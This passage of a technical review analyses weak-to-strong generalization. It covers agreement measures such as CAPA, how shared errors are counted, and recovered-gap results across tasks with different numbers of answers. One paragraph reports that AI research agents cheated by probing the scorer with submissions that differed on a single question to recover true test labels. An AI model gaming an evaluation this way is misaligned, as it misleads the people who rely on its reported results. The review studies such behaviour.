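When K is large, raw agreement also leaves more uncertainty about how many of the supervisor's errors the student repeats. Suppose that, on 1,000 questions, the supervisor makes 300 errors, the student makes 200, and they agree on 750. With two possible answers, the student must correct 175 of the supervisor's errors and get 75 questions wrong that the supervisor got right. It therefore repeats 125 errors, and the detection rate is 58%. With ten possible answers, the two can also disagree when both are wrong, so the student could repeat anywhere from 50 to 125 errors, which puts the detection rate between 58% and 83%.

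Corrected agreement can be above zero without any copying, because the same questions can be hard for both models. Suppose the supervisor is right on 90% of the easier half of a two-answer test and 50% of the harder half, while the student is right on 100% and 60%. If their errors are independent within each half, they agree on 70% of all questions. Corrected agreement is then 0.21, although neither model influenced the other. The ceiling model is a useful comparison because it has the same pretraining as the student but wasn't trained on the supervisor's labels.

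Corrected agreement has an upper limit below 1 when the accuracies differ. A student that is 10 points more accurate than its supervisor must disagree with it on at least 10% of questions, so in the example corrected agreement can't exceed 0.74 with two answers. A low value after training may simply reflect a large accuracy gain. The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true value of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 questions.

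### Kappa, error consistency and CAPA

Several published measures use this correction but define chance agreement differently.

| Measure | Chance agreement | Two different wrong answers count as |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | For each answer, multiply how often each model gives it, then add up the products | Disagreement |
| Error consistency | ws + (1 − w)(1 − s) | Agreement |
| CAPA | ws + (1 − w)(1 − s)/(K − 1), with average probabilities in place of accuracies | Disagreement |

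Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure agreement between people who sort items into categories, where there may be no answer key. Kappa does not adjust for accuracy. If a model gives each of K answers equally often, its chance agreement with any other model is 1/K. Two models with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.80 and independent errors would then have a kappa of 0.24 with two possible answers and 0.52 with ten, just because both are often right. Multiple-choice questions raise a further problem because option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next.

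Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) asked in *Beyond accuracy* whether image classifiers fail on the same pictures as people. Their measure, *error consistency*, applies kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong, "irrespective of the number of choices". This corrects for the agreement expected from the two observers' accuracies alone. But if a picture shows a dog and one observer answers "chair" while the other answers "car", error consistency counts this as agreement.

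Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to count such answers as a disagreement. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. In the formula for chance agreement, CAPA replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability that the model gives to the right option.

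If each model puts all its probability on one answer, CAPA equals the corrected agreement in the worked example. For K = 2, it also equals error consistency, because the factor 1/(K − 1) is 1 and two wrong models must give the same answer, so both measures have the same observed agreement and the same chance agreement. For free-form answers, Goel and colleagues recommend putting all the probability on one answer and setting chance agreement to ws.

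Because CAPA uses the models' probabilities, it can differ from error consistency even on two-answer tasks. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, two models choose the same options on two questions but with different confidence, and error consistency is 1 while CAPA is 0.21. Two identical models can even have a CAPA of 0 if they are unsure. If both give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on every two-answer question, their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.68.

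All three measures change when only K changes. The student that rejects 40% of its supervisor's errors and 5% of the supervisor's right answers, and guesses a different answer each time, agrees with the supervisor on 84.5% of questions for every K when w = 0.70. The table uses the all-or-nothing version of CAPA and assumes that each model gives all answers equally often.

| K | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Error consistency | CAPA |
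|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.845 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.845 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

Error consistency rises most, because it counts every failed correction as agreement. CAPA rises because fewer guesses are correct as K grows, which makes the student less accurate and lowers the agreement expected by chance. CAPA could therefore differ by 0.1 between a two-answer and a ten-answer task even if the student gives a different answer from its supervisor equally often in both.

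The difference between CAPA and error consistency can be modest even with many options. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-form answers by 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, and measured the similarity between judges and models on the multiple-choice versions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.90 with CAPA and 0.85 with error consistency.

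### When wrong answers cluster

CAPA assumes that all wrong answers are equally popular. If models that miss a question choose its wrong answers with frequencies q₁, q₂ and so on, two independent models that are both wrong will coincide with probability q₁² + q₂² + …, and this sum should replace 1/(K − 1):

chance agreement = ws + (1 − w)(1 − s) × (sum of squared frequencies)

The *effective number of wrong answers* is 1 divided by the sum of the wrong answers' squared frequencies. On a four-option question whose wrong answers have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the effective number is about 2.6 instead of 3. The sum has to be calculated for each question before averaging. Otherwise the wrong answers may look evenly spread over the letters A to D even if every question has one very tempting wrong option.

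The replacement hardly matters for accurate models: with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.80, it raises chance agreement on the four-option question from 0.580 to 0.583. It matters much more when both models are often wrong. Suppose w = 0.40 and s = 0.50 on a ten-option test, and one wrong option accounts for 80% of each model's wrong answers while the other eight split the rest equally. The effective number of wrong answers is then about 1.6, and chance agreement is 0.39 instead of 0.23. If the models agree on half the questions, corrected agreement falls from 0.35 to 0.18.

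When two language models both answer a question wrongly, they tend to choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions and found that this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Random choice among 1.7 equally popular wrong answers would produce the same rate, so 1.7 is the effective number of wrong answers. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42% against an expected 13%, which gives an effective number of 2.4. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The effective number there was little more than one, and with errors this concentrated, a multiple-choice test behaves much like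 a test with two possible answers.

These rates reflect both tempting options, which affect most models, and similarities between particular models. Kim and colleagues found higher agreement on errors between models from the same company and between more accurate models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) separates the two influences. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. A pair scores above zero only if it shares wrong answers more often than estimated.

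The better baseline depends on the purpose. An experimenter should discount errors that most models make anyway when testing whether a student learned an error from its supervisor, but must include them when measuring how many of the supervisor's errors would go unnoticed.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and found that more accurate models had higher CAPA with one another. They conclude that models' mistakes become more similar as capabilities grow. However, part of the rise might come from the baseline's assumption that all wrong answers are equally popular. If capable models can rule out the implausible options, their remaining errors will fall on fewer answers and coincide more often by chance. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, but that check does not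 address the number of tempting options.

### Agreement in the OpenAI experiments

Under plain fine-tuning, the raw agreement reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy on the language tasks, the chess puzzles and the preference task alike. Independent errors could not produce such high agreement, because

chance agreement − w = (1 − s) × [(1 − w)/(K − 1) − w]

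and the right-hand side is negative whenever the supervisor does better than guessing (w > 1/K) and the student is less than perfect. Differences in difficulty can't explain it either, provided the supervisor does at least as well as guessing on every kind of question. The student must therefore have either copied some of the supervisor's systematic errors or shared them from the start.

The course of training suggests that copying was part of the cause. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Misconceptions the student already had would not explain this fall. On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but this isn't a usable method because finding the peak requires true labels.

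Burns and colleagues also found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students. They had not expected this, since a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels, including the errors. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting one another's errors, at least with limited training data.

The finding that larger students copy fewer of the supervisor's errors comes from the language and preference tasks, which all have two answers. On such tasks, a student's rate of agreement with the supervisor's errors is its own error rate on the questions the supervisor got wrong. The finding is therefore equivalent to saying that larger students are more accurate on those questions. Even without copying, a student whose errors were independent of the supervisor's would repeat 30% of the supervisor's mistakes if its accuracy were 0.70, and 10% if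 it were 0.90. On a task with many answers, a larger student could copy fewer errors without being more accurate, because it might reject the supervisor's error and then make a different one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates accuracy from correlation in the two-answer case. In the notation used here, the share of questions that both models get wrong is

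(1 − w)(1 − s) + ρ√[w(1 − w)s(1 − s)]

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example with 125 repeated errors in 1,000 questions, independence accounts for 60 and correlation for 65, which makes ρ about 0.35.

In one of their comparisons, shared errors fell even though the errors were no more independent. They asked 15 models whether claims were true, and also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activations. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written answers, while both probes in a pair accepted only 9.1%. The correlation between errors was no lower for the probes (0.28) than for the written answers (0.25). The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate. Larger students could share fewer errors with their supervisors for the same reason, and raw agreement on errors can't rule this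 out.

### Does similarity predict the gain?

Goel and colleagues tested whether a student gains more from a supervisor that makes different mistakes. They paired four supervisors of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 two-answer language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. The students trained with the confidence loss.

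The experimenters used CAPA to measure the similarity between the supervisor and the student before the student had learned from the weak labels. This similarity had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's later gain, so students gained more on tasks where they had initially differed more from their supervisors. After adjustment for the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the initial student, the correlation was −0.35. Squaring these correlations shows that similarity accounts for 72% of the variation in gains without the adjustment, and 12% of the remaining variation after it.

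A supervisor that is much more accurate than the initial student can improve it more, and a large difference in accuracy also limits how high CAPA can be. The accuracy gap would therefore produce a negative correlation between CAPA and the student's improvement even if the pattern of errors had no effect.

The adjusted result is also less certain than it would be with 180 independent training runs. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task, so the runs are closer to 15 independent observations. A correlation of −0.35 among 15 observations would not be statistically significant. Goel and colleagues also dropped three smaller supervisors after finding that some students lost accuracy by learning from them, so it is unclear whether the relationship holds for very weak supervisors. They note that they have shown a correlation and not a cause.

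They measure gain as the student's improvement over its own initial accuracy rather than as PGR, so their gain includes the improvement needed to catch up with the supervisor.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training | 82.5% |
| Ceiling | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or ceiling right | 89.2% |

The student gained 7.4 points, of which the first 4.1 only brought it level with its supervisor. The PGR calculated from these averages is 0.46. If a student starts far behind its supervisor on a task, its gain could be large by Goel and colleagues' measure while the PGR is still near zero.

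### Where supervisor and ceiling disagree

Goel and colleagues also divided the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling answered them correctly. For this analysis, they trained the ceiling on the same true labels as the supervisor.

| Supervisor | Ceiling | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | about 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | about 12% |

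They attribute the 71.9% to elicitation, meaning training brought out abilities the student already had. They attribute the 42.2% to knowledge the supervisor had and the ceiling lacked, and conclude that students could in principle surpass the ceiling by combining both.

A student can beat a coin flip in one of the two middle groups just by favouring one of the two models, so comparing its accuracy in each group separately with 50% is misleading. A student that always sided with the ceiling would score 100% where only the ceiling was right and 0% where only the supervisor was. One that sided with the ceiling 71.9% of the time, regardless of which model was right, would score 71.9% and 28.1%. The student in the experiment did well compared with chance in the first group and slightly worse than chance in the second.

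Every such rule gives two scores that add up to 100%, as does a coin flip. The student's scores add up to 114.1%, or 57% on average. The student leaned towards the ceiling's answers, but it also picked the correct model's answer more often than a coin flip would, though only by about 7 points on average.

The 42.2% is better compared with the result for a model that has the student's abilities but has never seen the supervisor's labels. Goel and colleagues found that training on a different random half of the true labels changed about 11% of a model's predictions, so they regard the 12% accuracy in the last group as mostly random flips. Compared with that 12%, the supervisor's contribution to the 42.2% looks substantial. This comparison probably overstates the contribution, though, because questions that the supervisor answered correctly are likely to be easier than those that both models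 missed, and retraining alone would probably correct more than 12% of them.

The student followed its supervisor more closely on questions it had trained on than on new ones. Among the training questions that only the ceiling model got right, the student was right on 56% and so gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 44%, compared with 28% on new questions. Among those that only the supervisor got right, the student gave the supervisor's answer on 59%, compared with 42% on new questions.

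The average accuracies imply that only the ceiling was right on about 10% of test questions and only the supervisor on about 3%. Combining these shares with the student's scores gives a rough detection rate of 41% and a spoiling rate of 5%, almost the same as for the guessing student in the earlier worked example. All 15 tasks had two answers, so we can't tell from these results whether the real students would also have lost almost all of their PGR on four-option questions. If they had rejected the same 71.9% of the supervisor's errors on four-option questions and guessed among the other three options, they would have been right on 24% of the questions the supervisor got wrong. The ceiling's success on the questions the supervisor got wrong in the actual tasks is only weak evidence that the students would have done better, since the ceiling also had only two answers to choose from.

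## Recovered gaps measured on two-answer and many-answer tasks

Experimenters have measured PGR on true/false items, chess moves, image labels and free text. Some of the lowest values come from two-answer tasks, and some of the highest come from a task with 1,000 possible answers. These results don't fit the idea that two-answer tasks overstate what a student can do, since PGR should then be lower on tasks with more answers.

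### The 2023 results by number of answers

In its three main settings, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used language models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. A side experiment used image classifiers. The table gives PGR for plain fine-tuning on the weak labels.

| Task | K | PGR | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | 2 | above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | rises |
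| Preferences between chatbot replies | 2 | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | no marked change |
| Chess puzzles | about 30 to 35 legal moves | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 0.4 when the models are close in size | falls |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 0.58 and 0.42 | lower for the stronger of two students |

The preference task has only two answers, yet its PGR stayed low even when the supervisor and student were close in size. On the chess task, students recovered much more of the performance gap from supervisors close to their own size.

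Burns and colleagues raised PGR on the preference task without changing the number of answers. Before the usual training, they trained the student to write both the good and bad replies in the preference data, without labels showing which ones people had preferred. This added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 to PGR, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the point of highest true accuracy, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4, comparable to the language and chess results. Finding that point requires true labels, but the result suggests that the low PGR was partly due to how the student was trained.

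On chess, a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap from the same supervisor. The pretraining data for these models already included many games, all by players rated at least 1800. Some students with much weaker supervisors found the right move less often than the same model did without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't show this kind of harm, because it compares the student with its supervisor and not with the same model before fine-tuning.

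Burns and colleagues got better chess results by *bootstrapping*. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest model. This worked because chess students recovered much more of the performance gap from a supervisor close to their own size. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on preferences.

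The large answer space might explain why weak supervisors did so badly at chess, but the training also differed. Chess students trained on their labels for five epochs without early stopping, while students on the language tasks trained for two, with early stopping based on their agreement with held-out weak labels. The chess students therefore had more opportunity to learn their supervisors' mistakes.

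Burns and colleagues trained the student on only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. On both the two-answer language tasks and the many-answer chess puzzles, this helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.

The paper prints all the accuracies for only one of the four experiments, the one on ImageNet. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The students were linear classifiers built on the features of two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the larger reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%.

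The larger student improved on AlexNet by 7.6 points and the smaller one by only 4.1, but the larger student has the lower PGR, 0.42 against 0.58, because its ceiling was much further above AlexNet's accuracy. To gain 7.6 points, it must have corrected at least 17.5% of AlexNet's errors. Random guesses among the 999 other labels would have corrected almost none. The realistic alternatives are fewer than 999, since terriers, for example, are mostly confused with other terriers, but the student still had to choose the right one.

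### The confidence loss

The largest improvement in the 2023 paper, from a median PGR of about 0.25 to nearly 0.80, came from the confidence loss on the language tasks. The loss changes the label that the student learns from:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own firm answer

The weight α starts at 0, so the student first learns the task from the weak labels. Over the first fifth of training, α rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. Under plain fine-tuning the target is 0.30, which pulls the student towards "false". If α is 0.75 and the student's firm answer is "true", which counts as 1, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student learns to be slightly more confident in "true".

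The student's firm answer depends on a cutoff. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, a student that rated 28 of the 32 statements in a batch as probably true would train itself to call nearly everything true. Burns and colleagues prevented this by setting the cutoff at the median rating in each batch, so that 16 statements count as true and 16 as false.

For tasks with unbalanced labels or more than two answers, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of each answer from the supervisor's predictions. But with 1,000 equally common labels and batches of 32, every batch would lack at least 968 labels and couldn't be sensibly balanced. Free text has no fixed list of answers whose shares could be estimated. Burns and colleagues also tried a version that multiplies the two models' probabilities and doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. They thought it might suit generative tasks, but on two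 language tasks it did worse than the main version, though better than plain fine-tuning.

The rest of the loss works with any number of answers, because the student's most probable answer can serve as its firm answer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) applied the confidence loss to ImageNet and to Amazon reviews, where the model predicts a rating from one to five stars. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested it on three true/false tasks, with GPT-2 supervising the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B. In the table, s is the accuracy after plain fine-tuning.

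| Task | K | w | s | c | PGR, plain | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science | 2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| CosmosQA, reading | 2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Amazon star ratings | 5 | 67.7% | 68.6% | 69.4% | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 0.61 | 0.68 |

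The loss helped on the task with 1,000 answers and hurt on one of the two-answer tasks. Jeon and colleagues tested three pairings of models on the star ratings, two of them both with and without a change of reviewers, and the loss lowered PGR in all five comparisons. The drop from 0.53 to 0.27 amounts to only 0.4 points of accuracy, because the supervisor and ceiling were 1.7 points apart.

The effect of the confidence loss also depends on the supervisor. When a better model, Qwen-1.8B, supervised the same student on BoolQ, the loss raised PGR from 0.18 to 0.33. EleutherAI found that the loss did better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 two-answer datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI's student had 8 billion parameters, a size at which the loss also had little benefit in the 2023 results. So having two answers makes the balancing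 step possible but doesn't ensure that the loss will help.

### What the automated researchers exploited

Wen and colleagues used a two-answer task, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base, and the test included replies from datasets that neither model had trained on. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, ran experiments for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the human researchers.

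The experimenters then applied the agents' best method to two other tasks, adjusting its settings but not its design. According to Anthropic, it recovered 0.94 of the gap on judging solutions to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, about twice what the best human-tuned method achieved on code. These tasks also have two answers, because the model only has to decide whether a given solution is right. Both accounts report PGR without the accuracies used to calculate it, so it is unclear how many percentage points of accuracy were gained.

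Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93 on the preference task. The two best methods rely heavily on the task having two possible answers.

The method that scored 0.93 checks whether the student's preference survives a change of order. If a model gives reply A a 90% chance of being better than reply B, it should give B a 10% chance of being better than A when the two swap places. In general, p(A over B) should equal 1 − p(B over A). The method makes small random changes to the student and keeps moving in directions that raise

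score = (1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

where p is the probability that the model gives to one reply and p′ is the probability that it gives to the other after the swap. The first factor rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence. With p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1, the score is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A model that always favours whichever reply comes first might give p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.9, for a score of only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The calculation needs no labels, true or weak.

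A multiple-choice version could shuffle the options and check that the model still picks the same one, but K options have K! possible orders. This check can't be used on questions that don't list options.

The same method also searches the student's internal activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. The search doesn't show which end of the direction means "better", so the method uses the orientation that agrees with most of the weak labels. With two answers, the supervisor is needed only for this choice between two options. If a similar search found ten unnamed groups of answers, there would be more than 3.6 million ways to match them to ten labels.

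The method that scored 0.78 estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines this with the student's own initial judgment. On a two-answer task, it has to model two kinds of error, calling A better when B is and the reverse. A full version for ten answers would have to model 90, one for each way of mistaking one answer for another.

The other three methods would be easier to adapt. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trains first on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about and then on all of them, and none of its steps depends on K. Another shifts unreliable labels towards a probability of ½, which would become 1/K.

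Having only two possible answers also made it easier to cheat. Some agents worked out true test labels by submitting two sets of predictions that differed on a single question. With two answers, changing one prediction always changes the score, so the better score reveals the label. The agents would have needed more attempts if there were more answers, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score unchanged. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

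When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with data about which replies people find helpful, the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the longer account identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues blame the small gain on how they asked for the model's initial preferences. They had it choose between the letters A and B in a single step, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The production task was also a choice between two replies, so a larger answer space can't explain the small gain.

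### Image labels when the supervisor meets unfamiliar data

Jeon and colleagues mainly studied supervisors that label a different kind of data from what they learned on. They used AlexNet as the supervisor and the larger DINO model as the student, the same pairing as in the 2023 experiment. In the first three datasets, the supervisor learned from images from some wildlife cameras, hospitals or time periods and labelled images from others. In the fourth, ImageNet, it labelled the same kind of images it had learned from.

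| Images | K | w | s | c | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, tumour or not | 2 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 0.02 |
| Satellite images, by land use | 62 | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −0.01 |
| Wildlife photographs, by species | 182 | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 0.04 |
| ImageNet, no change | 1,000 | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 0.61 |

(Each PGR is an average over ten runs, so it can differ slightly from the value calculated from the average accuracies.)

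The two-answer task recovered no more of the gap than the tasks with 62 and 182 answers, and the task with the most answers recovered far more than any of these three. The unfamiliar data explains these results much better than K does. Jeon and colleagues' own method has the student learn from several supervisors and gradually give more weight to the more reliable ones. With three supervisors, it raised the average PGR on the first three datasets from 0.02 to 0.16.

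Another of their experiments keeps the 1,000 ImageNet labels and changes only the quality of the pictures. AlexNet supervised the smaller DINO model on clean photographs and on 19 kinds of corrupted ones. PGR was 0.74 on the clean photographs, where AlexNet's accuracy was 56%, 0.44 on oversaturated ones (46% accuracy) and −0.09 on those with a frosted-glass effect (11% accuracy). The four corruptions on which AlexNet was most accurate also had the four highest PGRs, in the same order. On the other 15, where its accuracy was below 30%, no PGR exceeded 0.06.

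On pictures with one kind of random noise, AlexNet was right 5% of the time and the ceiling was 40%, but PGR was −0.01. With 1,000 possible labels, such low supervisor accuracy need not prevent the student from recovering some of the gap. AlexNet was still right 50 times as often as expected from guessing, and if it had spread its errors evenly over the other 999 labels, the right label should usually still have been the most common one for each kind of object. The errors were probably concentrated on a few labels, or followed patterns that the student could learn.

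On the clean photographs, PGR also varied between two versions of the same experiment. Burns and colleagues got 0.58 for this pair of models, against 0.74 here. The student's accuracy was about 62.0% here and 60.7% in their experiment, which is enough to explain the difference in PGR because the supervisor and ceiling are only 7 to 8 points apart.

Jeon and colleagues also included four-option medical questions. A supervisor trained on an Indian medical exam answered 25.7% of questions from a US exam correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Its student, the 70-billion-parameter Meditron, reached 27.6%, and the ceiling was 36.4%, for a PGR of 0.18. This PGR is higher than the one on the tissue slides, where the supervisor scored well above chance.

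### Text generation with the same supervisors

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the same five small models supervised both a two-answer task, the true/false version of SciQ, and a generation task, *slot filling*. In slot filling, a model reads a request to a home assistant and writes out details such as the name of a restaurant. The task has no fixed K, although the right words usually appear in the request. Its score, SLU-F1, gives partial credit for nearly right answers.

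The ceiling was 0.898 on SciQ and 0.748 on slot filling. The table shows plain fine-tuning, with PGR calculated from the average scores.

| Supervisor | SciQ, w | SciQ, s | SciQ, PGR | Slots, w | Slots, s | Slots, PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.717 | 0.808 | 0.50 | 0.660 | 0.687 | 0.31 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.699 | 0.807 | 0.54 | 0.665 | 0.660 | −0.06 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.685 | 0.775 | 0.42 | 0.680 | 0.702 | 0.32 |
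| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.729 | 0.823 | 0.56 | 0.651 | 0.690 | 0.40 |
| TinyLlama | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.60 | 0.676 | 0.667 | −0.13 |

(The paper prints a PGR of 0.000 for TinyLlama on slot filling, which doesn't match its own scores.)

Every supervisor produced a lower PGR on slot filling than on SciQ. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 0.52 for SciQ and 0.18 for slot filling. The confidence loss raised PGR for all five supervisors on SciQ but for only one on slot filling, which widened the difference between the tasks to 0.63 versus 0.17.

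This is the expected result if two-answer tasks inflate PGR, but the experiments differ in other ways. The SciQ student was Qwen-7B, trained on 5,000 weak labels, while the slot-filling student was Llama-2-7B, trained on 2,000. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was 17 to 21 points on SciQ but only 7 to 10 on slot filling, so the slot-filling PGRs are much noisier. With OPT-1.3B as supervisor, the standard deviation of PGR over three training runs was 0.715.

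The difference almost disappears when the student learns from all five supervisors at once. Without the confidence loss, PGR was 0.64 on SciQ and 0.61 on slot filling. A large answer space could help here, because supervisors that make separate mistakes will seldom give the same wrong answer, while on a true/false item there is only one wrong answer to give. The method of combining the labels also matters. When the experimenters instead trained the student on the single answer that the five supervisors together rated most probable, PGR on slot filling was only 0.04. The paper suggests that TinyLlama's poor answers caused this.

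Some ways of combining supervisors have to change when a task has more than two answers. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2026) started from AdaBoost, a method for two-answer tasks that trains a series of models and weights each model's vote by log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is its error rate. A model with a 30% error rate gets a weight of 0.85, and one with a 40% error rate gets 0.41. An error rate above 50% would make the weight negative.

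The usual extension to K answers adds log(K − 1) to every vote, so any model better than chance gets a positive vote. A language model chooses each *token*, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of thousands. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the added term is 10.8 and the two votes become 11.7 and 11.2, so the better model counts for only 4% more than the worse one. Agrawal and colleagues therefore replace the term with one based on the small model's error rate before training, so a supervisor gets a positive vote only if training has improved it.

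For some generation tasks, it isn't obvious what K should be. Jeon and colleagues trained students to write better chatbot replies. The students could write anything, but they were trained on the supervisor's choices between two existing replies and scored by GPT-4o's choices between their reply and one alternative. When supervisors trained to recognise helpful replies had to label harmless ones, the win rate was 59.8% for the supervisor, 61.4% for the student and 67.0% for the ceiling, giving a PGR of 0.22. A win shows that GPT-4o preferred the reply to one alternative, which is a much easier standard to meet than giving the one right answer to an arithmetic problem.

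### Free-form mathematics

Numerical answers to mathematics problems are clearly right or wrong, and K has no useful limit. On such problems, *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* reports a PGR of −0.26, while *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports PGRs from 0.07 to 1.27, depending on the training method.

In both studies, the supervisor solved between 11% and 12% of the problems and the performance gap was 6 to 8 points. The recovered gaps cover a wider range than all the two-answer results with exact figures. The training method can evidently make a large difference on a task with unlimited answers, although performance gaps this small also exaggerate differences between students.

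The 0.94 that Wen and colleagues' agents achieved on mathematics cannot be compared with the −0.26 because the tasks are too different. Their student judged finished solutions rather than producing its own, and it was trained with a method found through hundreds of hours of automated search. Its supervisor's labels also beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, whereas a supervisor that solves 11% of problems gives its student mostly wrong answers.

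### How much the number of answers explains

Even in experiments that use only plain fine-tuning on one supervisor's labels, PGR does not fall steadily as K grows. The table lists the exact figures from the later experiments.

| K | Task | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | True/false questions, tissue slides | 0.02 to 0.60 |
| 4 | Medical exam questions | 0.18 |
| 5 | Amazon star ratings | 0.11 to 0.53 |
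| 62 | Satellite images | −0.01 |
| 182 | Wildlife photographs | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | ImageNet, clean and corrupted | −0.09 to 0.74 |
| No fixed limit | Slot filling | −0.13 to 0.40 |

The 2023 preference results, at about 0.1, would fall near the bottom of the first row.

PGR varies more among two-answer tasks than it does in the clearest comparison between answer spaces. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-2 was about equally accurate on SciQ and BoolQ and supervised the same student on both, but PGR was 0.46 on SciQ and 0.04 on BoolQ. The number of answers can't explain that drop of 0.42, which is larger than the drop of 0.34 from SciQ to slot filling.

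Researchers have also put more effort into two-answer tasks than into many-answer ones. Burns and colleagues designed the balancing step of the confidence loss for balanced two-answer data, and Wen and colleagues' agents developed their methods entirely on a two-answer task. None of the many-answer experiments involved a comparable search for methods. The best PGRs on two-answer tasks may therefore be high partly because people and agents have tried harder to raise them.

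None of these experiments changed the number of answers while keeping the questions, models and training the same, so the lack of a steady decline doesn't rule out a substantial effect of K. In the earlier example based on Luce's rule, going from two options to ten lowered PGR from 0.54 to 0.36. Results that differ this much for other reasons could easily hide a drop of that size.

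## How to measure error correction separately from error detection

An experimenter can measure error correction separately from error detection by comparing the supervisor's answer, the student's answer and the true answer on each test question. Each question then falls into one cell of a table. The table below uses invented counts for 2,000 questions with ten options each.

| Supervisor | Student right | Student wrong, same answer | Student wrong, different answer | Total |
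|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,330 | impossible | 70 | 1,400 |
| Wrong | 144 | 360 | 96 | 600 |

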